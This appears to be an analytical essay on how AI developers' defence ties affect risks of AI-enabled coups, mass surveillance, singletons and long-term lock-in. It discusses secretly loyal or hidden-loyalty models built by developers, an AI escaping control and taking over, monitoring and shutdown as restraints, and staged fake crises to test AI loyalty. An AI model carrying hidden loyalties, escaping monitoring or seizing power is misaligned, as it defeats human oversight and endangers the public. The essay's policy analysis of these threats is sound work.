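Military ties can both increase and reduce the danger from secretly loyal models. Such a model is much more dangerous if it runs weapons than if it answers customers' questions, and it would get access to weapons through defence contracts. But defence agencies also have better reasons than most customers to test for secret loyalties, and more experience of looking for traitors. The risk is greater if the agency itself is part of the plot, since classified work limits how many outsiders could discover it.

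A small group could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategic planning or persuasion before anyone else has them. It would not have to replace the civil service before using these abilities to take power. It might find compromising material about the judges and generals who stood in its way, or plan a sequence of moves that its opponents couldn't understand in time to stop.

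Developers' ties to national security institutions make it easier to use AGI to take lasting power if they give one office early and secret use of a developer's best model. They make it harder if they let several agencies see the model, or if they help officials find out that a company's leaders are keeping a dangerous capability to themselves. The Pentagon's preference for several suppliers also makes it harder, as long as the suppliers' models are about equally good. If one model is far ahead, having seven weaker ones elsewhere in the department may not offer any protection.

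The economist Tyler Cowen favours military work with AI, and in *The AI arms race* (2026) he calls for faster technological development and careful military procurement. But he thinks the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

A would-be dictator has a selfish reason to hesitate before using AI to seize power. An online commenter on Davidson and his co-authors' work points out that people who rely on AI for this have to trust it, and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. This would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. That risk should worry any ruler who understands it, but people who attempt coups already accept a considerable risk of death.

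### The slower route

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over the state without anyone planning a coup. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work instead, the state would come to depend mainly on taxes on AI profits and have less to gain from educated, healthy and contented citizens.

*Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people, are a partial precedent. Their governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people further than oil does, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks.

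Each step towards such a state could look reasonable. Governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival countries, to save money and to replace officials who might take bribes. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. By the time a leader wanted to ignore voters, their cooperation might no longer matter much.

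The government could tax AI and share the money, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, whereas part of their power over the state had come from its dependence on taxing that income. A government that pays everyone's living costs can also threaten to stop the payments.

The oil comparison is inconclusive, because Norway grew rich on oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. A democracy that prepared for AI revenue might do equally well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. That assumption may be too simple, since if AI damaged the institutions that keep an economy running, the investment, power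 supply and political support that AI needs might suffer too.

Military ties matter less to this slower route than to a coup. Competition between states pushes governments to adopt AI, but most of the change would come from tax offices, courts and private employers adopting it. Developers could therefore contribute to this change even if they refused every defence contract.

### An order to read a million people's messages

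Suppose a president secretly and unlawfully orders an agency to read the private messages of a million citizens and report anyone organizing opposition.

Each of the million people watched sends or receives 40 messages a day, so the agency has 40 million to read. An analyst who reads ten a minute for most of a working day gets through 4,000, so the agency needs 10,000 analysts. That is 1% of the people it watches, and Barak notes that 1% of East Germans served as informants for the Stasi, the secret police. Adding one supervisor for every ten analysts, and 100 lawyers and technicians, brings the total to 11,100 people.

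An AI model could do all the reading. The agency would still need people to approve the order, connect the data, run the computers and receive the results, which might take 30 people. If each participant independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the programme, and each costs $100,000 a year, the two versions compare like this:

| | Human analysts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could refuse or leak | 11,100 | 30 |
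| Chance that at least one leaks | More than 99.99% | 3% |
| Yearly cost | $1.1 billion | About $4 million |

The AI accounts for only about $730,000 of the cost, assuming that each message contains 50 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and that a million tokens cost $1. Legislators control spending and would have some chance of noticing a missing billion dollars, but a government could hide $4 million in almost any defence budget.

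Ordinary software had removed much of the protection before modern AI. If a keyword search discarded 98% of the messages, 200 analysts could read the rest. With 20 supervisors and the same 100 lawyers and technicians, 320 people would take part, and the chance of a leak would be about 27%. AI would reduce the number of people further and understand messages that a keyword search misses.

Assuming that people decide independently whether to leak overstates the chance of a leak. A president can also choose 30 loyalists much more carefully than 11,100 employees, and if that lowered each person's chance of leaking to one in 10,000, the chance that any of them leaked would fall to 0.3%. But the 30 would know more about the programme than a typical analyst, and some would be hard to replace. The agency could keep running after a hundred analysts resigned, but it might not if it lost the one engineer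 who understood the data connection.

The government would also need people to act on what the AI found in messages. If the AI reported 10,000 people, arresting them would require police, cells and judges, and many of the officials involved could refuse. Threatening a few hundred of the 10,000 with tax investigations or embarrassing disclosures would require far fewer officials. Such surveillance would therefore be most useful against a small group that the ruler especially needs or fears, such as the 190 lawmakers who got into the building in Seoul.

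### How well would the safeguards work?

Armed forces are usually slow to adopt technology, which may give a country years in which people's refusal to follow orders still matters. The Pentagon has recently adopted some AI tools quickly, as the growth of GenAI.mil shows, but people who use a chatbot to draft a memo can still object to what the memo orders. It would be more worrying if the Pentagon began removing people from decisions about whom to investigate, detain or attack. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the role of AI in the security forces for this reason.

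Competition between agencies helps too, because a ruler who controls one of them may face resistance from the others. In South Korea, police and anti-corruption investigators arrested Yoon in January 2025, although his security service had blocked their first attempt. But Yoon also had loyalists in several institutions. If agencies that used to check each other all ran on AI that took instructions from the president's office, their formal separation would provide little protection.

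In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked evidence of the agency's secret mass collection of data. Barak thinks the public might never have heard of it without him. An AI system could make abuses easier to prove if it kept a full record of the instructions it received, but someone the ruler couldn't dismiss would have to hold the record.

Courts can act quickly when someone brings them a case. An American judge blocked the harshest measures against Anthropic within a month, but a month is a long time in a coup. South Korea's Constitutional Court confirmed Yoon's removal four months after he declared martial law. A parliamentary vote, held within about two and a half hours of the declaration, saved the country that night. It succeeded because the soldiers sent to prevent it were late and, as ArcaMax reported, reluctant to attack the protesters.

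An AI might also refuse unlawful orders. A model that did so reliably could be a better safeguard than soldiers, because it would have no family or career for a ruler to threaten. But soldiers differ from one another, and Yoon found that he could rely on only some of them. Thousands of AI agents that are copies of the same model will probably all refuse or all obey, and a ruler who could retrain the model could remove every refusal at once. A government may also treat a model's refusals as a defect, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

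Even a model with good values may fail to recognize an unlawful order. In Barak's tax example, each agent gets one person's file and carries out an ordinary audit. An agent that sees only its own file can't tell that everyone being audited opposes the president, whereas a human inspector might realize this from reading the news.

Barak still thinks that imperfect safeguards could prevent *mass* surveillance, because an operation on that scale gives them many chances to work. If a monitoring system flagged only one message in 10,000, it would produce 4,000 alerts a day in the example above. That might be enough to expose the programme, if the alerts went to someone outside it. If a ruler spied on only 50 people, the same system would produce about one alert every five days, which would be much easier to miss or explain away.

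### When does inertia fail?

The commenter claimed that institutional inertia would not hold once people in power could use AGI to set up a dictatorship. This is much too strong if it means that inertia would fail as soon as AGI exists. Somebody would still have to buy the model, connect it to government systems and give it authority before it could command the police, and many of the people it would replace are in a position to delay this. The claim is true but uninformative if it means that inertia would fail once a ruler could already govern without anyone's cooperation.

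One way inertia could fail sooner is if AGI is so capable that a few people with exclusive access to it could defeat everyone else without first installing it across the government. This would require something close to the overwhelming power that Aschenbrenner imagines.

People might also give in before the AI had replaced anyone. If Singh is right that soldiers try to join the winning side, a president might only need to convince them, perhaps by bluffing, that his AI had made resistance hopeless. For the same reason, soldiers might turn against him if the AI failed in public, or if a few generals openly refused and nothing happened to them.

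The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that institutional inertia fails as a safeguard if governments hand over work to AI faster than anyone sets up a way to check how they use it. There are early signs of this gap. While GenAI.mil was gaining hundreds of thousands of users, most posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI unit were empty. This suggests that the Pentagon is adopting AI without waiting for oversight to be in place. It doesn't show that inertia is failing now, because the work on GenAI.mil is mostly harmless.

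The weaker claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because officials who would refuse to help with a coup may still willingly help automate their agency, which saves money and breaks no law. Once AI systems do the agency's work, later officials could not block a coup by refusing to take part. A president with no interest in dictatorship could oversee this automation, and a later president could then use it to seize power.

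The commenter's argument was about AGI arriving under the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029. If AGI arrives in 2028, Trump would have about a year to replace enough soldiers, officials and local authorities to stay in office. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models quickly, but it only had to change the software, not the people who used it. With so little time, a self-coup would have to rely mostly on exclusive access, or on persuading people that resistance was pointless.

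## How could the ties shape who controls the world after AGI?

A president who used AGI to stay in office illegally would still share the world with nearly 200 other governments. One of them might defeat him in a war, and his own people could see others living better abroad. The forum commenter feared a global takeover by a singleton, meaning a power with no outside rivals.

### What counts as a singleton?

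In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent challenges to its rule and must control the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. Even a world government would not qualify if there were independent colonies in space within reach of Earth.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life while it enforces a few background rules. He also imagines a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that once enough people follow it, everyone else gains by joining. If the code coordinated the whole world, he would count it as a singleton even if there were no government. In an early message, Bostrom (1998) explained that the term did not imply a single mind. Predicting that AGI will produce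 a singleton therefore gives very little information about what life under it would be like.

A singleton's main attraction is that it could solve problems that need everyone's cooperation. It could end arms races and stop rival groups from wasting the resources of space in a rush to colonize it. If it existed early enough, it could also stop one state or small group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's wealth. Anyone who fears both an arms race and a singleton therefore faces an awkward trade-off, because a singleton would end the race for good.

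One danger of a singleton is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization. When a state adopts a disastrous policy today, others may overtake it, invade it or set a better example, and some of its people can leave. None of this would work against a singleton. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* likewise argues that people could no longer "vote with their feet". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also disputes the benefits, arguing that a powerful global government would probably increase the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

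Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organizations. But a trend over thousands of years is weak evidence about the next twenty, the period that matters for today's developers.

### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom later used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead big enough to let whoever has it dominate the world. To get one from AI, the leader would have to use AI to speed up its AI research and pull away from its rivals. It would then have to turn the better AI into military or economic power, and use that power to stop its rivals before they caught up.

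The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose a rival stays four months behind the leader. If AI's abilities, on some suitable scale, double every year, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the rival. If research speeds up until abilities double every month, the leader is 16 times as capable.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's armed forces. With a couple of years' lead, better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down.

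A lead in AI research could be hard to turn into control of the world. A developer with 16 times its rival's research ability does not have 16 times as many drones, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Meanwhile the rival can steal the developer's model, train its own on that model's answers or sabotage the developer's data centres. A nuclear power needs only a few surviving missiles to do extreme harm to an attacker, which makes Fearon's doubts about a reliable first strike important here. Bostrom writes that wider use of cryptography might make highly centralized singletons harder to form.

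History also gives a reason to expect power to stay divided. The Mongols controlled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, and the British Empire about a quarter of each, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Communist governments ruled about a third of humanity in the mid-1980s, but never under a single command.

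A state may also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. This precedent is only mildly comforting, because a leader who had seized power illegally at home might have fewer scruples about attacking rivals.

Lock-in could still happen if power were divided. 80,000 Hours suggests that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future is for a regime to entrench itself in one of today's great powers and use that country's influence.

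### Why past dictatorships ended

A singleton doesn't have to last. *What is lock in* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel in which an AGI singleton locks in its values only if they are stable.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of their subjects' lives, were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. In extracts from his chapter on the subject, published on the economics website Econlib (2005), he observes that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's regime fell in a war after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death.

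Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad can destroy that belief. Soviet party members could tell that people in the West were richer and happier, and many stopped believing in their system. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves this succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison.

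*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) also argues that these regimes needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A ruler with AI servants might not bother to do this, so an AGI dictatorship could be less violent than Stalin's and still be impossible to remove.

In an extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both figures are guesses, and the lower one reflects how many unlikely steps the regime would have to complete.

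### How AI could keep a ruler's goals in place

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written documents do this poorly, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a technology they never saw. A stored AI mind that had learned the views of the institution's founders in detail could answer new questions. Keeping several copies would help protect the data from errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error between checks, errors occur independently, and the institution relies on what most copies agree on. The chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine. The institution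 would spread the copies around the world so that a single fire could not destroy them all.

Perfect copies of the data don't guarantee that an AI will stay loyal, because an AI that works in a changing world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and stage fake crises to test their loyalty. For a hard decision, it could start up fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and let them vote. A very cautious institution could ban new technology and philosophy altogether, so that hard decisions rarely came up.

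The institution must also prevent anyone from destroying it. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it already has unchallenged military and economic dominance. It would then need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. It could in principle assign an AI to watch each person on Earth.

In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Using that much computing to watch each of the world's 8 billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about six times the world's economic output. Computing has historically become between six and 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance would cost between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, of which only the lower figure is affordable. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to make the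 world much richer, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone this closely.

Lock-in could also begin without anyone intending it to be permanent. A ruler might at first seek only a few decades of stability, and later extend it to centuries. If AGI made technology and politics change much faster, even rulers who cared only about surviving to old age would want to slow that change.

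### How strong is the case for lock-in?

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident about storing goals and defending a dominant institution, and less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring contact with aliens. Their main security worry is that a single hack might damage a very centralized system worldwide.

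Holden Karnofsky had earlier used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and one of the two weakest parts of his argument. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail but can't give a historical example, because no institution has ever worked this way.

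Removing old age might change less than Caplan's theory suggests. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that *AGI and Lock-in* cites, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if people didn't age, because most lost power in some other way first. To keep dictators in power much longer, AI would also have to deal with coups, revolts and wars.

A dictator must also decide who can change the AI's instructions. If it obeys whoever holds a certain office or password, the succession problem remains, and people have a much stronger motive to seize that office. A bodyguard or a nephew might kill the dictator and inherit a perfectly loyal army. The dictator can avoid this by building an AI whose goals nobody can change, but then he can't fix a mistake he notices later. A cautious ruler might keep the power to make changes until he died, which would leave him exposed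 to a coup for as long as he lived. This makes rapid lock-in less likely, but not impossible.

### What the ties change

Anthropic's main leverage over the Pentagon was that only Anthropic could train the next version of Claude. AGI might remove that leverage, because by definition it could do nearly all the intellectual work of AI research. An agency with the weights of an AGI and enough chips could use it to train a successor. A contract that looks harmless for today's models could therefore give an agency far more power if its terms stayed unchanged after AGI.

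Control of a model depends as much on the chain of command as on who holds the weights. A defence contract normally puts a model under officers who answer to the president. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" limits what those officers may order, but in a secret programme the government's own lawyers will usually be the first, and perhaps the only, people to decide what is lawful.

A developer could train a model to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders, or to obey whoever is using it. The Pentagon's interest in models that rarely refuse favours the second approach. Finnveden and his co-authors describe a better possibility, in which an institution resists all changes except those made through a process such as democratic voting. But the methods that would protect a constitution for a thousand years could also protect a dictator's wishes for that long.

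Who knows about a project also matters. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that states will take over AGI development and recommends that they publish their alignment methods but keep their capabilities secret. It argues that sharing alignment methods would make every country less likely to lose control of its AI, and that the state sharing them would give up almost no advantage because they don't help anyone train a bigger model. However, the post notes that some methods, such as training on human feedback, improve both alignment and capability.

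A bigger problem is that a would-be dictator can read the published methods too. Publishing them would help protect against an AI that nobody controls, but it might make an obedient one easier to build. Outsiders also wouldn't learn from a general method what goals a particular classified model had. They would need test results for that model, which an army would be much less willing to publish.

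### Five possible controllers

| Controller | How it might gain control | What might restrain it | Effect of the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Gives orders to agencies that already use the model | Courts, elections and unwilling officials | Put the model inside his chain of command |
| Military command | Runs the model on its own secret networks | Civilian authority and rivalry between services | Give it working copies and trained operators |
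| Company's leaders | Train the model and can build in hidden loyalties | Employees, investors and the government | Let officials watch them, but may give their model access to weapons |
| Coalition of states | Pools chips or runs a joint project | Vetoes by members | Make allies dependent on one member's companies, unless the members share control |
| The AI itself | Escapes control, or receives more and more decisions | Monitoring and the ability to shut it down | Give it military systems to run, and its users reasons to hurry |

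Of the five, a president has the best claim to command an AGI, because voters chose him and can replace him. He also gains the most from preventing voters from replacing him, because he already controls the police and the army. A military command could seize the weapons most easily, but its officers would have to justify the seizure to their own troops, and that protection weakens as machines replace the troops.

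Leaders of AI companies have feared for years that a rival could use AGI to take power. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes an email from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in which OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". But a chief executive has no army, and a government that understood what was happening could send police to the data centre. The company would have to take control before the government noticed, or have allies inside the government. Ties to the government make officials more likely to notice, but they also make the company more likely to find allies.

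A coalition of democracies, such as Amodei's entente, is the controller least likely to serve one person, as long as several members have to approve any change to the AI's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that states that distrust each other might jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise, which each would trust more than it trusts the other side. However, if the coalition's AI ran on American chips under American orders, the allies would have little more than a promise that they would share control. Caplan also fears that exaggerated warnings of catastrophe will become the excuse for a world government that later turns totalitarian, and a coalition created to deal with the dangers of AI could easily become that government.

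An AI in charge would not grow old, have children to favour or need a successor. If it had good goals, it might be the best of the five. But if its goals were slightly wrong, nobody could vote it out, so the case for it depends on people checking its goals much more reliably than they can today.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, AI researchers and executives began to argue openly about "handoverism", the idea that people should plan to let AI systems take charge. Unnamed sources in an Axios report quoted by thezvi claim that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions. Executives at rival companies attacked that view, and some people believed Amodei held it.

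Amodei called the accusation absurd. He wrote that autocrats have claimed for thousands of years that their rule is faster and wiser than democracy, and that the answer to them "applies word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished running the world from doing a job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants limits on AI that builds its own successors, and said Anthropic doesn't expect this to be safe for Claude to do without meaningful human supervision. Thezvi thinks this response matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to the alleged view was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that Amodei didn't give.

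Boaz Barak of OpenAI also wants people to stay in control, with trusted AI systems monitoring the others and staying ahead of them. According to thezvi's summary, this would require capping the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know how to do that. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle, but organizations that bet on the machines have kept winning.

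Thezvi concludes that most of the companies dislike handoverism but have no real alternative to it. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligence. This may be too gloomy, since nobody has seriously tried a slower pace yet. But he is right that "democratic control" needs explaining. If ministers approved every plan an AI wrote because they couldn't follow its reasoning, the AI would run the government in practice, even though the ministers had legal authority over it.

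Military competition makes this kind of drift more likely. 80,000 Hours notes strong resistance to letting AI make military decisions, but expects that rivalry could weaken that resistance if AI proved much faster than human officers. A general may well object to a handover and still accept each step towards it because the other side has just taken the same step. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans in military decisions addresses this fear, but it is unclear how either side would check that the other was complying.

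### Could better alignment make dictatorship more likely?

The forum commenter feared two kinds of singleton, one with an unaligned AI and one with an AI aligned to a dictator. Their probabilities depend on three others: the chance of a singleton (S), the chance that its AI is aligned (A), and the chance that an aligned one serves a narrow group (N). The chance of a dictatorship is then S × A × N, and the chance of an unaligned singleton is S × (1 − A). All the numbers here are invented:

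| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a singleton (S) | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that it is aligned (A) | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that an aligned one serves a narrow group (N) | 30% | 50% |
| **Dictatorship** | **4.5%** | **14%** |
| **Unaligned singleton** | **15%** | **12%** |
| Aligned singleton that serves people broadly | 10.5% | 14% |
| No singleton | 70% | 60% |

Alignment is more successful in Case 2, and dictatorship is three times as likely, but most of that increase comes from the other two changes. If only A rises, from 50% to 70%, the chance of dictatorship rises from 4.5% to 6.3% while the chance of an unaligned singleton falls from 15% to 9%, so the two bad outcomes together become less likely.

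The ties could affect all three numbers. Government help that protects or widens a developer's lead could raise S, and if the developer used that lead to work on safety, A would rise too. Secrecy and a single chain of command could raise N. People who favour the ties because they would make AI safer may be right about A, but the result could still be Case 2.

Whether better alignment does more good than harm also depends on how bad each outcome is. In Case 1, of every ten singletons that would have been unaligned without better alignment, three become dictatorships and seven serve people broadly. Better alignment is then harmful overall only if a dictatorship is more than 3.3 times as bad as an unaligned singleton. In Case 2, half become dictatorships, so it is harmful if a dictatorship is more than twice as bad. 80,000 Hours considers permanent totalitarianism as bad as extinction or possibly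 worse. Anyone who thinks it is much worse has a reason to care more about who will control AGI than about how well it obeys.

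## Would refusing military work, or setting conditions on it, reduce the risks?

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because its analysts could not watch it all. Google supplied some of the software. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and roughly a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

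Maven continued without Google, and Palantir became its main contractor. By 2025 its contract for the Maven Smart System was worth up to about $1.3 billion, compared with perhaps $15 million for Google's original work. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, won a Pentagon contract that July and joined the agreements for classified networks in May 2026.

People who favour working with the military can argue that refusal achieves nothing, because if another company always steps in, a developer that declines the work only changes who gets paid. The eight classified agreements made about two months after Anthropic's exclusion seem to support this.

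### What does refusal still achieve?

Anthropic's refusal hardly delayed the military. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker repeats. Substitutes were largely in place by the time Claude was being phased out.

A developer's refusal denies the military a capable model only if every other capable developer also refuses. Suppose there are three others, and each independently has a one-half chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is then one in eight. A public refusal might raise that chance by persuading the others, but competitors that agree not to serve a customer may break antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that some senators wanted an antitrust exemption for AI. Congress would be very unlikely to intend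 such an exemption to cover a joint boycott of the Pentagon.

Refusal might also leave the military with a less capable model. A weaker model is less useful for surveilling a population, but if the military uses it to help choose targets, its mistakes may kill more of the wrong people. And if careful companies are the most likely to refuse, the work goes to careless ones.

The dispute did much more to draw public attention. Boaz Barak of OpenAI observes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that Anthropic's earlier defence contract had attracted relatively little notice, whereas people parsed every published word of OpenAI's. That June, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly all had new bills on autonomous weapons or military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Iran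 war probably prompted some of this, but the public argument over the same subject may also have contributed.

Google's pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months as a norm. Anthropic's two limits may also have had some effect on its competitors. OpenAI faced a backlash for making its deal, and in March it publicly promised that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, the Los Angeles Times reports. That promise suggests OpenAI expected people to care about these limits.

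Refusing military work or setting conditions on it does little to slow the race to AGI, because defence contracts bring in so little of the developers' money. The better argument for refusal is about who controls AGI. A developer that has refused once and survived has shown officials and its own staff that it can refuse again.

### Does taking part give influence?

Barak would rather his company, OpenAI, stayed away from weapons and spying. But he thinks its deal with the Pentagon, and the publicity around it, gave the industry a chance to treat mass surveillance like biological weapons, as a danger that companies measure and report on. OpenAI could start with the least risky uses. In early 2026, he wrote that the company would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for the time being, and that its leaders had promised to announce any change.

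Anthropic's experience partly supports him. The Pentagon worked under the company's limits until the dispute, and a company that refused to sell to it would not have had that influence. OpenAI says it got the Pentagon to drop the clause asking for models that rarely refuse. If that is true, it is another example of a supplier's influence.

The Pentagon gave up very little in other concessions. Barak himself doubts that anyone would ever have used a large model in a distant data centre to steer a killer drone, because autonomous drones are attractive mainly for their ability to keep flying when the enemy jams their signals. He thinks OpenAI's models are more likely to eventually help people select targets, which the contract permits.

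Manhattan Project scientists had about as much expertise as any insiders could. In 1945 the government's Interim Committee consulted a panel of four physicists about using the atomic bomb. None was a full member of the committee, which could ignore their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that officials set up the panel partly to placate worried scientists. Other scientists protested in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, but the United States still bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

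After World War II, scientists lobbied Congress against a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large say over atomic energy. Their wartime work had made people listen to them, and they had much more success with Congress than within the chain of command. In 1946, Congress created a civilian commission. An AI developer that wants lasting influence might similarly do better to press for a law while officials still value its help than to count on being consulted later. A developer has the least influence over a customer in the disagreements where it matters, because the customer can end the relationship.

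### Who should hold the power instead?

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He argues that a few oligarchs hold a weapon of mass destruction and are embedding it in the security state, and that the public has to win what he calls a sovereignty question. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

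Confiscation would be legally difficult. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the act could authorize even a government monopoly on the chips used for frontier training. The political difficulty is worse. Ackerman writes for the American left and distrusts the security state, but the act gives its powers to the president, so confiscation in 2026 would have put every frontier model under Donald Trump and that same security state.

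In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control in any form. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, from "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, and some senior Trump officials have held early talks with developers about federal stakes. Thierer expects officials to favour particular firms and uses, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

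Thierer's warning about government shares in AI developers seems right. A government that owns part of a developer makes money when the developer grows, so it has less reason to slow it down. But he is mostly concerned with innovation, competition and free speech. Competition protects against a private dictator only while several companies are about equally capable, and the fear is that one of them pulls far ahead.

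The government may become less dependent on developers without nationalising any of them. The administration has asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than 50 times the combined ceiling of the four Pentagon contracts of 2025. By late 2026, the budget package containing the request looked unlikely to pass. If Congress did fund the infrastructure, an agency that held a model's weights could run the model on government computers.

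### Do the terms matter more than the amount of control?

The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) has argued for years that governments should oversee frontier AI, and he opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen considers this hypocritical. Wiblin answers that nobody sensible supports "more" or "less" government control in general. Someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object to the chief using it to collect bribes.

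Wiblin also disagrees with the technology writer Ben Thompson, who thinks Anthropic was naive. Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei claims, no state will let a private company keep it on the company's own terms. Wiblin accepts this as a prediction but not as a justification. He also doubts that it describes what happened, because a government worried about private control of powerful AI would have dealt with the whole industry, tightened security against spies and asked Congress for new laws. Instead, the US government punished one company over a contract.

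Wiblin hoped that Anthropic would set a legal precedent protecting the entire industry. Anthropic won in California, but in September the D.C. Circuit set nearly the opposite precedent, so the charge of naivety looks stronger now than when he spoke.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, calls such limits undemocratic. He points out that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he wants elected leaders to make that decision. Wiblin thinks this could be a fair reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not to crush a company that declines the work. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits, because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies' limits on military use as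 wanted the military to be free to use the tools however it liked.

Wiblin is right that the terms matter more than the amount of control, but this leaves open who should set them and who can change them. In his example, the imagined secretary's successor could renegotiate the contract.

Employees who oppose classified work want a say in whether their company does it. Hundreds of Google's staff protested in April 2026, but the company's classified agreement became public the same week. A much larger protest against the Maven contract had worked eight years earlier. Staff have the most power when many of them protest, they are hard to replace, and the contract is small. The Maven contract was tiny, and Google could give it up without losing its place in a market that all its rivals had entered.

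### What if the danger is the company?

A commenter under Wiblin's transcript worried that people in the effective altruism movement were becoming uncritical supporters of Anthropic because it had stood up to someone worse. The worry is fair, because a chief executive could build a hidden loyalty into an AGI without a defence contract, and if the company refused all contact with the government, fewer officials would be able to notice.

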